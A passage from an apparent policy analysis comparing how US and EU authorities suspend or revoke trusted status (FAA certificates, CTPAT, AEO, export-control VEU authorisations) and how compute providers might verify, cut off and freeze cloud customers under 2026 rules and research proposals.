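Pilots' unions and business-aviation groups asked the NTSB to drop this assumption. They argued that review means little if the holder can't dispute the facts. The FAA replied that nobody can investigate the facts properly in five days, and the holder will get a full decision within 60 days anyway. The NTSB kept the assumption but wrote into its rules that judges may consider the holder's evidence about the emergency, according to *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots.

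That evidence can change the outcome. In one case the NTSB described, the FAA accused a pilot of leaving a drug-testing centre before the test was complete. He had passed a breath test, and within about three hours he passed a drug test at the same centre at his own expense. The judge granted his petition because the results suggested that he was not an immediate danger, whatever had happened earlier.

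GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) counted 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991. Five of these, about one in ten, were later overturned or reduced to a lesser penalty. The share may have been higher among operators that appealed. Air Trek, an air carrier that lost its certificate in an emergency revocation, persuaded the Board in 2009 that the FAA's case was unsupported, and the Board later awarded it legal fees.

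GAO's figures are old and do not show how many of the remaining revocations were correct. But a quick hearing on the merits probably helps a firm more than challenging the "emergency" designation, because the firm can dispute the facts.

A fast appeal also does not shorten the investigation that precedes it. NTSB rules allow a judge to dismiss allegations more than six months old, unless they would show that the holder is unqualified. AOPA's *Acting unethically?* complains that the FAA sometimes investigates for months or years, then alleges a lack of qualification and seeks an emergency revocation to get around that rule. AOPA speaks for pilots, but the criticism is fair, because an agency that has known about a danger for a year needs to explain why it cannot wait another month.

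### What TSA could borrow

The FAA and TSA both close aviation businesses to prevent deaths, but only the FAA has to prove its case to an outside judge. The severity of the danger can't explain this difference, since an airliner with faulty maintenance can kill as many people as a bomb.

Secrecy is a better explanation. The FAA can often rely on maintenance logs and flight records, whereas TSA's evidence may come from an informant or an intelligence report. But Congress has already dealt with that problem for individuals. If the FAA takes away a US citizen's certificate because TSA considers that person a security threat, the citizen is entitled to a hearing before a judge who is not bound by TSA's findings. Any appeal goes to a panel whose members cannot be TSA employees, must have the necessary security clearance and can see all the relevant documents. TSA's withdrawal rule does not give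 freight forwarders access to such a judge or panel.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* lists seven positions and about $3.1 million for its judges' office in fiscal 2026, and that office hears appeals from pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair shops. CTPAT would add only about 33 appeals a year even if every suspended or removed firm appealed, since CBP recorded at most 166 suspensions and removals in five years.

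But such a small office is easily disrupted. When federal funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the NTSB furloughed all its judges and postponed every hearing, including those in emergency cases, according to its *Notice of Unavailability* (2025). The FAA's emergency orders stayed in force, so an operator waiting for its 30-day hearing had to remain grounded until the judges returned.

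## Partial sanctions, publicity and readmission

An FAA emergency order grounds an operator completely, and a TSA withdrawal can close a screening business. Customs authorities can instead withhold a single benefit, or one of two authorisations, while they find out how serious a lapse was. These milder sanctions also do less harm if they turn out to be a mistake, though that may no longer hold once the firm's customers hear about them.

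### Losing part of the status

Of the benefits CBP normally suspends after an incident, only the allowance members get in its risk scores directly affects inspections. A haulier that loses access to the fast lanes waits longer at the border, but officers won't necessarily open its trailer. If CBP suspects that smugglers are using a member's trucks, suspending only its fast-lane access punishes the firm but does little to help find the drugs.

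The value of each benefit also depends on the business. The lanes at land ports are for trucks, while shipping lines can use separate lanes at seaports that speed up unloading, as GAO describes. Losing the land lanes could ruin a cross-border haulier's schedule without affecting a shipping line.

CBP could also treat a member as if it were in a lower tier. Under the U.S. Code, Tier 3 members can receive fewer examinations than Tier 2 members, quicker release at every threat level and a place in joint exercises. CBP's power to deny benefits "in part" seems wide enough to let it withhold only these extra benefits. That would suit a firm that has let its additional precautions lapse but still meets the minimum criteria. It would not suit a firm with a broken fence, because Tier 2 also requires a sound fence.

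How much warning a member gets seems to depend on the kind of lapse. CT Strategies' *CTPAT Suspensions*, a guide from a consultancy that employs former CTPAT directors, says that a member that fails to submit its security profile gets automatic emails from the portal, several follow-ups from a CBP specialist, and usually a final warning of 7 to 14 days before CBP suspends it. After a security breach, CBP may cut off the member's access to the fast lanes at once while it reviews the case. The consultancy sells help with suspensions, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but this part of its account fits CBP's own notice. Late paperwork is less urgent than a suspected smuggling route, but it is still odd that a firm that forgets a form can expect a clearer warning than one that CBP may wrongly connect with a crime.

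In the EU, a firm that holds both AEO authorisations can have just one suspended. If it fails only on security, it keeps its customs simplification authorisation (AEOC). If it fails only on professional competence, perhaps because its one qualified customs specialist has left, its AEOC is suspended and it keeps its security authorisation (AEOS), under Article 30 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/2446. The same split applies to revocation, according to Agencia Tributaria.

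This works only for those two requirements. The other requirements apply to both authorisations, so a firm that becomes insolvent, for example, loses both. The forwarder with the broken scanner would probably keep its AEOC. The one with the false screening records might lose its AEOC, since customs could reasonably doubt its other records too.

Suspending a firm's AEO status can also affect its other permissions. Under Article 30, customs must suspend any decision that relies on that status or on the requirement the firm failed, which could include permission to use a simplified procedure. Suspending such a permission doesn't automatically suspend the firm's AEO status.

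### The way back

Before a firm can return to CTPAT, it must accept a corrective action plan that sets specific objectives with a date for each, and CBP staff monitor its progress through unannounced visits. A firm that failed a validation must fix every weakness before CBP fully reinstates it. Unannounced visits are useful because a firm can easily lock its gates and count its seals on the day of a scheduled one. The air carrier GAO described had a new incident on the day it was reinstated, which suggests that the visits should continue after a firm returns.

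According to CT Strategies, the suspension letter explains the reasons and lists what the firm must do to regain its status. CBP did not do this properly for Seko, which received the conditions for reinstatement before the details of its faults.

The firm then has the 90 days of its suspension to respond to the letter's recommendations and required actions, as Stagl (2023) reported in *Progressive Railroading*. If it does not respond, or CBP considers the response inadequate, CBP removes it from the programme, and the firm must wait a year before reapplying.

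A haulier that did nothing wrong can appeal and perhaps wait months for a decision, or accept a corrective plan for a fault it doesn't have and perhaps return within weeks. Many innocent firms will presumably accept the plan, and their files will then look like those of firms that admitted a failure. CBP could avoid this by letting a firm carry out a plan without accepting the allegation.

The EU is stricter about readmission because it bars new applications for three years after a revocation. A firm that replaces its managers and rebuilds its security in six months must therefore spend another two and a half years under ordinary treatment. During that time, customs cannot use the prospect of AEO status to encourage the firm to keep its standards up.

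The rule has a reasonable defence, since revocation should mostly affect firms that did not fix the fault during the reply period or the suspension, and the long bar gives firms a strong reason to act in time. But three years seems too long for an honest firm that was slow, and a year, as in CTPAT, would probably be enough. Three years is easier to justify for a firm that forged its records. The U.S. Code is more flexible about dishonesty than either rule, because it requires CBP to suspend or expel, for "an appropriate period of time," a member that knowingly gave false information.

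The European rule is less harsh because the authorisations are separate. A firm that loses only its AEOS can keep its customs simplifications for the whole three years.

### How partners find out

CBP gives CTPAT members an online tool, the Status Verification Interface, for monitoring their business partners' status. CBP's *C-TPAT Status Verification Interface (SVI) Overview* explains that only certified members can use it, and only to look up other certified members. Both firms must have agreed to share their names.

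CBP's *C-TPAT Portal 2.0 Trade User Manual* (2014) describes a portal where a firm asks a partner to monitor it, and the partner then sees either "Certified" or "Not Certified". CBP has since planned a newer portal, so the screens may have changed. CBP emails partners connected through the system when a firm's status changes, according to the compliance vendor Veroot.

Customers outside CTPAT cannot use the check. Those who can use it learn very little, because "Not Certified" could mean that the firm forgot to file a form or that its drivers were carrying cocaine. A member may also still appear as "Certified" after CBP has cut off its access to the fast lanes, as CT Strategies points out, because the label need not change while CBP reviews an incident.

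In air cargo, a firm's partners use its status to decide whether to screen its goods, so a late update is dangerous. Even if an EU authority meets the 24-hour deadline for marking a withdrawal in the database on supply chain security, an airline could check the database in the afternoon and load cargo from a firm that lost its status that morning. If the authority suspects a bomb plot, it should call the airlines as well as update the database.

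Airlines and forwarders use TSA's database of known shippers to check whether they may send a shipper's goods on a passenger aircraft. TSA's regulations require them to submit corrections when they learn that a shipper's details have changed. The accuracy of the American records therefore depends partly on private firms that want to keep the shipper as a customer. In the EU, the authority that withdraws a shipper's status is responsible for recording the withdrawal.

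A customs suspension can also affect a firm's trade abroad. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021) lists the data that CBP exchanges with countries whose trusted-trader programmes it recognises, including the firm's name, identifying numbers and "account status". A foreign customs service that sees a suspension may stop giving the firm lighter checks. The list does not include the reason for a suspension, so foreign officials could treat a suspension for an overdue form like one for a drug seizure unless they ask CBP for more information.

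### The haulier that heard from its customers

A Canadian carrier learned from its customers that it had been suspended, and the suspension lasted nine days. According to the Canadian Trucking Alliance, as reported by Trucknews, the carrier's reputation with those customers suffered badly, and it lost several potential customers whose business would have brought in tens of thousands of dollars.

The carrier eventually learned that the cause was a few cargo-seal incidents over several years, during which it had taken almost 200,000 shipments across the border. The alliance put the violation rate at 0.00004 percent, which can't be right because it would mean less than a tenth of one incident. It probably meant a proportion of 0.00004, or 0.004 percent, which is about eight incidents.

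Eight faulty seals in 200,000 shipments is a good record if the cause was careless paperwork, but it is less reassuring if someone opened the trailers, because smuggling can take just one. Only the carrier's side is on record, and CBP may have known something that the alliance did not. The alliance also said that CBP had suspended carriers for as few as three seal violations. It asked for a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, which is a modest request for scattered incidents over several years.

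### Two railways in 2023

On 22 August 2023, CBP suspended two of the largest US freight railways, BNSF and Union Pacific, for 90 days. BNSF had been a member since 2003, according to Stagl, and CBP had certified Union Pacific in December 2002.

The railways' customers heard much sooner than the Canadian carrier did. Worrell reports in *Class I Briefs* that, according to BNSF, its customers in the programme learned of the change when CBP issued the suspension. Union Pacific notified all its customers three days later, in its *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Notification* (2023), and said it expected no delays. BNSF also expected none.

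Neither railway explained what had gone wrong. BNSF declined to comment beyond its advisory, and CBP did not answer a request for comment from Stephens (2023, *Customs agency suspends BNSF and Union Pacific from anti-terrorism partnership*). Shippers therefore had no independent way to judge the railways' reassurances.

GAO's audit gives only a hint of the reason for the suspensions. CBP's log lists 34 incidents involving rail members in fiscal 2023, up from 24 the year before but well below the 62 in fiscal 2020, so a sudden surge in incidents is an unlikely explanation. Officials told GAO that they had been working with rail carriers on certain security risks since 2020. The suspensions may have been part of that effort, or a response to one serious incident.

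Members could not rely on the status check for part of the suspension. Livingston's *CTPAT portal unavailable September 15th to 30th, 2023* (2023) reported CBP's announcement that it would close the portal to trade users for those two weeks to install a new version. The closure fell within the railways' 90-day suspension, which was due to end on 20 November.

Publicity was probably less of a threat to the railways than to the haulier. A shipper in the western United States who was unhappy with one railway would normally turn to the other, which CBP had suspended on the same day. A haulier's customers can choose among many competitors, most of them in good standing. The same notice on a status page can therefore harm a small firm much more than a large one, even when the small firm's lapse is less serious.

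### Telling partners before anything is proved

The U.S. Code provides for publishing a list of suspended and expelled members in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, only when they knowingly gave false information during validation. CBP must also wait until the appeal process is over, which is seven months after its decision if the firm appeals on the last permitted day and the Secretary takes the full time to decide. The statute has no equivalent provision for a member that CBP suspends over a drug seizure.

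A firm can be put on a public list for lying to CBP but not for a truckload of drugs. This distinction makes sense because a firm that knowingly lies is at fault by definition, whereas the drugs may belong to a criminal who used an innocent haulier. Waiting for the appeal before publishing also protects innocent firms, because a correction in the Federal Register will not bring back customers who left months earlier.

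The status check largely bypasses this caution. It reveals a suspension to the firm's business partners, whose reactions cost it money, though not to the general public. The partners may find out on the first day, long before an appeal, and the label does not indicate that the firm might be innocent.

Partners have a legitimate interest in knowing about a suspension. An importer that keeps using a compromised haulier may find drugs in its container and be named in CBP's incident log. It may also have promised delivery dates that assume quick border crossings. If CBP hides a suspension to protect the haulier, the importer bears a risk it did not choose.

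How quickly partners need to know depends on how they use the information. An airline relies on a forwarder's status instead of doing its own screening, so it must know at once, even if the allegation later proves false. An importer's need is less urgent because CBP does the border inspection. CBP can start examining the haulier's trailers more often the same day without telling anyone else, which gives the public most of the protection of a visible suspension.

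CBP can therefore reasonably leave a member's label unchanged during a short review, as long as it raises the member's risk score in the meantime. The review needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks, or partners could go on relying on a "Certified" label that CBP no longer believes. If CBP then suspends the firm, it should tell the firm before it tells the firm's partners, or at the same time, and the label should show whether the firm is under review, suspended or removed. CBP should tell partners about a reinstatement as quickly as it tells them about a suspension. Under this rule, the Canadian carrier's nine days would have ended before any customer saw a change.

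## Withdrawal without fault in export control

CBP suspends a CTPAT member because it thinks the firm has done something wrong. A firm can also lose trusted status without breaking any rules, because the government has changed its policy. This happened in 2025 to Samsung's and SK hynix's chip factories in China.

### Three names deleted from a list

On 29 August 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would take three factories off the VEU list. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), appeared on 2 September and took effect on 31 December. It named Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). The rule affected only two companies because SK hynix had bought the Dalian plant from Intel, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU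 Status for China Facilities* (2025) noted.

Samsung and SK hynix stood to lose broad access to US technology. Since October 2023, their Chinese factories had been able to receive nearly all items under US export control, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export authorizations expanded for Chinese facilities of Korean companies*. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits.

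The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the VEU programme a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies avoid licences, a privilege no US-owned chip factory in China had. It said that removing these companies from the programme would put them on a par with their competitors. Neither the announcement nor the rule accused any of the plants of diverting equipment, missing a report or breaking a condition.

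Officials from four departments had granted the permission deliberately, by name, after a security review, so "loophole" is an odd word for it. The complaint about unequal treatment is more serious, since a general authorisation gives its holder a real advantage over a rival that has to apply for licences. But Intel's presence on the list suggests that an American-owned factory once had the same privilege.

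The Bureau estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour each. The companies worried more about delays. An industry source said that new chipmaking equipment takes months to stabilise and that approval of every shipment was now uncertain (Jie, 2025, *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*). SK hynix made about 40 percent of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, at its Wuxi plant.

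The department did at least say that it intended to approve licences for keeping existing factories running, but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology.

### Licences for one year at a time

In September 2025, the department proposed a "site license" to Korean officials, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). The article reported on 30 December that Samsung and SK hynix could continue to receive equipment under an annual review. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* also reported the approvals.

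The September rule did not name the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but TSMC's Chinese operations lost their VEU privilege on the same day. TSMC said its Nanjing plant had received an annual licence for 2026, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Issues 2026 Chip-Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC*. Because one approval covers a year's shipments, the companies probably filed far fewer than 1,000 applications.

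The new licences are still much narrower than VEU status. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reported that they cover certain equipment in limited quantities and exclude upgrades and expansion. Yet both companies are upgrading. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, described rising spending on existing production lines through 2027. Samsung told Reuters it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Perhaps the department interprets "upgrade" narrowly, or the companies are using equipment that needs no American licence.

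SK hynix has had less success in Dalian, where it wants to install equipment in an empty cleanroom. It argues that filling an existing room is not an expansion, but the Commerce Department appears to disagree. In late October 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler repeated that the US did not want more American equipment going to China for upgrades or extra capacity, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department had not formally refused a licence, however, and executives from Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Solidigm is considering a $45 billion investment in two factories in New York, which the extra production in Dalian would help to pay for.

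The two sides were also still negotiating the Dalian plant's maintenance licence for 2027, with less than two months of 2026 left. Under the VEU programme, the government had to make and publish a decision before the plants lost anything. An annual licence lapses at the end of the year if the government does nothing. Until the government issues a refusal, SK hynix has nothing to appeal against, and it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials it is waiting for.

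Annual review has a sound security purpose, because a factory's equipment and customers change, and a permission with no end date can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. But the Dalian talks suggest that the yearly decision also gives the US government leverage over investment in New York, which has little to do with whether the plant is a risk.

### Who decides, and what they owe the firm

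Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that controls the VEU list. The committee's procedures, in a supplement to the export regulations, require a unanimous vote to admit a firm but only a majority to remove one, so a single department can block a firm's admission but not its removal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, a copy of the regulations on licence applications as they stood in May 2026, makes validated end-user (VEU) status "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part". The section lists no grounds for revocation and does not provide for notice, a reply or an appeal, though it requires a VEU to report promptly any material change to the information in its application. The Commerce Department therefore chose to give Samsung and SK hynix 120 days' notice, and could have given them a week.

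Ordinary administrative law does not fill this gap. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Three parts of the exemption matter here:

- The Bureau can issue a rule without publishing a draft or inviting comments, and it can put the rule into effect at once. It relied on this in September 2025.
- Section 558(c) does not apply.
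- A firm cannot use the Act's usual route to court, under which judges can cancel a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence.

A firm can still go to court, but on much narrower grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that face extra licensing requirements. Because ordinary judicial review was unavailable, the company had to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and showing that it had misjudged the evidence would not have been enough. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was unlikely to succeed.

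Constitutional claims are probably still available too, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as excluding them. But a VEU would have trouble showing a protected interest under *Roth*, because the regulation comes close to letting officials withdraw the status at will. A factory in China might also have no constitutional rights to assert. Solidigm, which is based in California, would be better placed to sue, but the authorisation belonged to the plant.

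### A general rule with three names in it

Even without the exemption, the government could have argued that it owed nobody a hearing because it was making policy. American law distinguishes general rules from individual decisions, and two old tax cases from Denver show how courts tell the two apart.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among nearby landowners. The Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to be heard on what each should pay. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and the court held that no individual owner had a right to a hearing. The court reasoned that hearing everyone affected by a general rule would be impractical, and that people can protect themselves through politics. The paving charge was different because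 it fell on a few people and depended on facts about each one's land.

The VEU rule resembles both cases in some respects. It affected only two companies, so the department could have heard them quickly. They have no vote in the United States, although the South Korean government could negotiate for them and evidently did. The department deleted three entries from a list that in October 2024 had also included a Boeing composites factory in Tianjin. It left the programme in place and did not change the conditions for joining, as it would have done by excluding foreign-owned chip factories in China. Under ordinary administrative law, withdrawing a permission from a named holder looks much more like an individual licensing decision than a general rule.

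But the department objected to any foreign-owned chip factory having the privilege, however carefully the owner had behaved, and TSMC lost its status too. So a hearing on the facts would have had nothing to settle. Even a chance to achieve compliance would have helped little, since nobody had alleged that these factories were out of compliance.

I don't think this is a disguised accusation against an individual firm, but the procedure could easily hide one. Suppose the department suspected a single factory of passing equipment to the Chinese military. It could delete the factory's name, cite competition policy and never have to show its evidence. To guard against this, the published rule could state whether the department alleges any breach, and the department could apply the same policy to every firm in the same position. If only one of those firms loses its status, the department should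 have to explain the difference and let that firm answer.

The companies could also have told the department whether 120 days was enough, without a hearing, if they had been given two or three weeks to comment in writing. They knew how long their spare parts lasted and which machines needed regular servicing from American engineers.

### Validated data centres

A year before the revocations, the Bureau extended the programme to data centres. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved sites receive advanced AI chips on VEU terms. Sites in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not apply.

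The applicant had to describe its guards, access controls, cybersecurity and suppliers, and normally list its current and potential customers. If it rented out computing power, it also had to explain how it checked its tenants' identities. Its national government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. The committee could then set conditions for the site, such as visits by US officials or a limit on the computing power it supplied to companies from countries of concern. Twice a year, the operator had to report which chips it had received, how it was using them and who its customers were.

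These demanding conditions come closer to vetting compute customers than anything in customs law, but the trusted party is the data centre. Its customers appear in its reports without gaining any status or rights of their own, and the operator would have to decide what to do about a suspicious customer.

The grounds for removing a data centre are as open-ended as those for a chip factory, because the same sentence on revision, suspension and revocation covers both. Losing the status could affect them quite differently, though. A chip factory constantly needs parts and service, so the loss disrupts it quickly. A data centre can't receive more chips under the authorisation, but those already installed will work for years. Revocation is therefore an effective way to stop a data centre from growing, but it does little to stop its current activities.

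The Bureau expected about ten applications, and it is unclear whether it ever admitted a data centre. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, rewrote the programme's terms as part of a worldwide licensing system. In May, the new administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but the rewritten terms were still in the regulations a year later. They no longer required operators to report how they were using their chips, and they required only operators in the "national" VEU category to list their customers.

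The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The data-centre programme is older than the rule and should survive it, presumably on close to its original terms. A company may still hesitate to pay for the guards and audits needed to qualify, after 18 months in which nobody could be sure which version applied.

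### What 120 days protects

A wind-down period lets a firm keep a permission for a fixed time after the government has decided to end it. This gives the firm time to adapt, whereas the notice periods in customs and aviation law give a firm time to argue that it should keep its status.

The 120 days allowed suppliers to deliver goods already on order to the Korean factories, service engineers to keep working, and the companies to apply for licences before they needed them. The period also gave the department time to replace its initial idea of licensing each shipment separately with the annual system. Neither side would have managed this in 15 days, and a sudden stop could have damaged production that customers around the world relied on.

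But the firms had to obtain licences within the 120 days, not just apply for them, and they could not control how fast the department worked. They seem to have received an answer only in the last days of December. A better rule would let a firm that applies early keep its old permission until the department decides. Section 558(c) already does this for ordinary federal licences when the holder of a continuing licence applies for renewal in time. The same rule would remove much of the pressure that SK hynix faces each December.

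The November 2026 rule gives less time. A data centre that was already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies has 90 days to get a licence to continue. Most of the rule took effect on publication, 19 November, although some shipments already on their way get 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

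One of the changes with immediate effect also withdrew trust without fault. The Bureau keeps a list of approved chip packagers, which could vouch that a chip was not powerful enough to need an AI-chip licence. They can no longer do so for designers in certain countries. The packagers stay on the list, and nobody has accused them of vouching falsely, but some of their customers will immediately need another way to meet the licensing rules. The Bureau acted quickly because it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through designers in third countries, and those companies could have used a long notice period to place more orders.

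The same problem makes a wind-down unsuitable after a security breach, such as the forwarder's false screening records. Until 31 December 2025, the Korean plants could still receive equipment under the old authorisation, without the quantity limits that came later. This was tolerable because the government had allowed such shipments for years and did not suspect the recipients of diverting them. If it had suspected a plant of passing equipment to the Chinese military, every delivery in those four months could have added to the harm, and the plant would have known how long it had to stock up.

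Even an honest firm has a reason to order early when it knows limits are coming. The department could have reduced this risk by capping deliveries during the wind-down at their usual level, perhaps the previous year's average. Existing production would have continued, but firms could not have used the notice period to build the extra capacity the policy was meant to prevent.

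## Who can cut off a compute customer and what that achieves

A data centre that does not get a licence under the November 2026 rule must drop its larger Chinese customers or risk its future supply of chips, and the customers have no part in the procedure. The government can therefore cause a customer to be cut off without deciding anything about that customer. More often, a cloud company itself decides to cut off a customer under its contract.

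### The rules in force in December 2026

No US law yet gives a compute customer a verified status that the government could grant or revoke. The nearest attempt is a January proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the companies' foreign resellers would have had the same duty, and providers would have had to report when customers used their services to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could also have banned customers from certain countries or set conditions for them.

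That proposal is not in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposal lost part of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI.

Two export-control rules are in force, and both put the duties on whoever ships or holds the chips. The first, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), lets the Commerce Department approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Previously, the department presumed it would refuse them. The exporter must describe how the recipient will check its own customers and list any remote users that are in China, Russia or six other countries, or have a parent company there.

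If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will keep out military users and other barred parties. The recipient must not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless the Bureau agrees. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

Under the January rule, exporters need an independent American laboratory to test the chips, and the Bureau may revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason." An exporter that uses that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells the Bureau that it has chosen another. The rule has no procedure for a remote user that turns out to be a risk.

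The second rule took effect on 19 November. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 2009, the Bureau had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

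Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

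Morrison Foerster points out that the limit covers data centres linked to work as one and data centres that change their use after the chips arrive. An operator that has complied for years could therefore need a licence because it takes on one new customer, or because a Chinese company buys an existing customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

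Congress has not settled whether the Commerce Department can regulate compute rental. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would bring remote access under the export-control statute. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

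IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a research institute, argues that existing controls do not clearly cover rented computing power and that the Senate's version of the act defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The November rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. It is uncertain whether that approach will hold up, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's assertions about earlier data-centre deployments contestable.

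The Bureau has so far been reluctant to make anyone switch machines off. Its May 2026 guidance allowed data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence to keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

### What researchers propose

Research proposals go further than the law, but they cover whom to refuse in more detail than how to remove a customer that has already passed the checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the most detailed scheme. The scheme would apply to customers whose work passes a threshold of total computation, set at first around the amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

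Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they already record how long each customer uses it. They could therefore see when a customer was approaching the threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access, and one whose funding was unclear might have to explain it or lose access too. The regulator could also direct a provider to pause or end service to any customer that violated the scheme.

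Egan and Heim list warning signs for providers to watch for after the first check. A customer might buy much more computing power than its stated project needs, its usage might look like training a model when it said it would only run one, or it might send large amounts of data to a country of concern. These signs are reasonable grounds for questioning a customer, but weak grounds for cutting it off, because a start-up might need more computing power when its product suddenly becomes popular, and a company might send data abroad because it has an office there. The scheme includes penalties for providers and rewards for whistleblowers, but it does not set out a notice period or an appeal for the customer.

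In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe compute providers as potential "enforcers" of AI regulation. A provider could refuse computing power to a developer without a required licence, decline to host a non-compliant model, or disable a system that was spreading by copying itself, like a computer worm. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

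A compute provider can see only part of what its customer is doing. Heim and colleagues think it can probably tell training from other work and measure how much computation a job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider currently can't verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It may therefore know that a customer is training a very large model without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The evidence for a cut-off will often have to come from a government, a whistleblower or another company.

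A newer proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would leave providers less discretion. They would have to deny computing power above a regulatory threshold to any unverified user and tie usage logs to verified identities. Regulators would inspect the logs and the customer records. Refusing a user would be simple, because the provider would only have to check whether the user is verified, but the proposal does not settle what evidence should end a verification.

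### Switching a customer off

A provider can stop a customer's work within minutes, but closing the account takes several separate actions:

1. **Disable the credentials.** The provider blocks passwords and access keys. It also has to cancel temporary passes that the customer's software already holds, since these can stay valid for hours. Someone already logged in to a rented machine may remain connected until the provider cuts the machine's network connection.
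2. **Stop the running jobs.** Blocking a password does not switch off a machine that is already working. The provider has to shut the machines down or pause them.
3. **Freeze the stored models and data.** The provider blocks reading, copying and deletion but keeps the files. This preserves evidence and lets the customer resume if the suspicion proves wrong.
4. **Block new accounts.** The provider compares new applicants with the old customer's owners, payment details, addresses and staff.

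A provider that wants to stop a customer from saving its model elsewhere must cut the network connection before notifying the customer, because models are quick to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would download in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, so even an hour's warning would give the customer enough time.

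If a provider stops a customer's training job by mistake, the customer should lose little finished work, provided that its checkpoints survive. These are files in which large jobs regularly save their progress because chips often fail. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Losing its place on the machines could be much worse for the customer, since the provider may rent a cluster of thousands of chips to someone else and have nothing comparable free for months.

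Services that a customer runs for the public, such as a hospital's software or a company's customer-service system, fail as soon as the machines stop, and a checkpoint does not help their users. A provider that is unsure of its suspicion could pause the customer's training jobs and keep its public services running, if it can tell the two apart.

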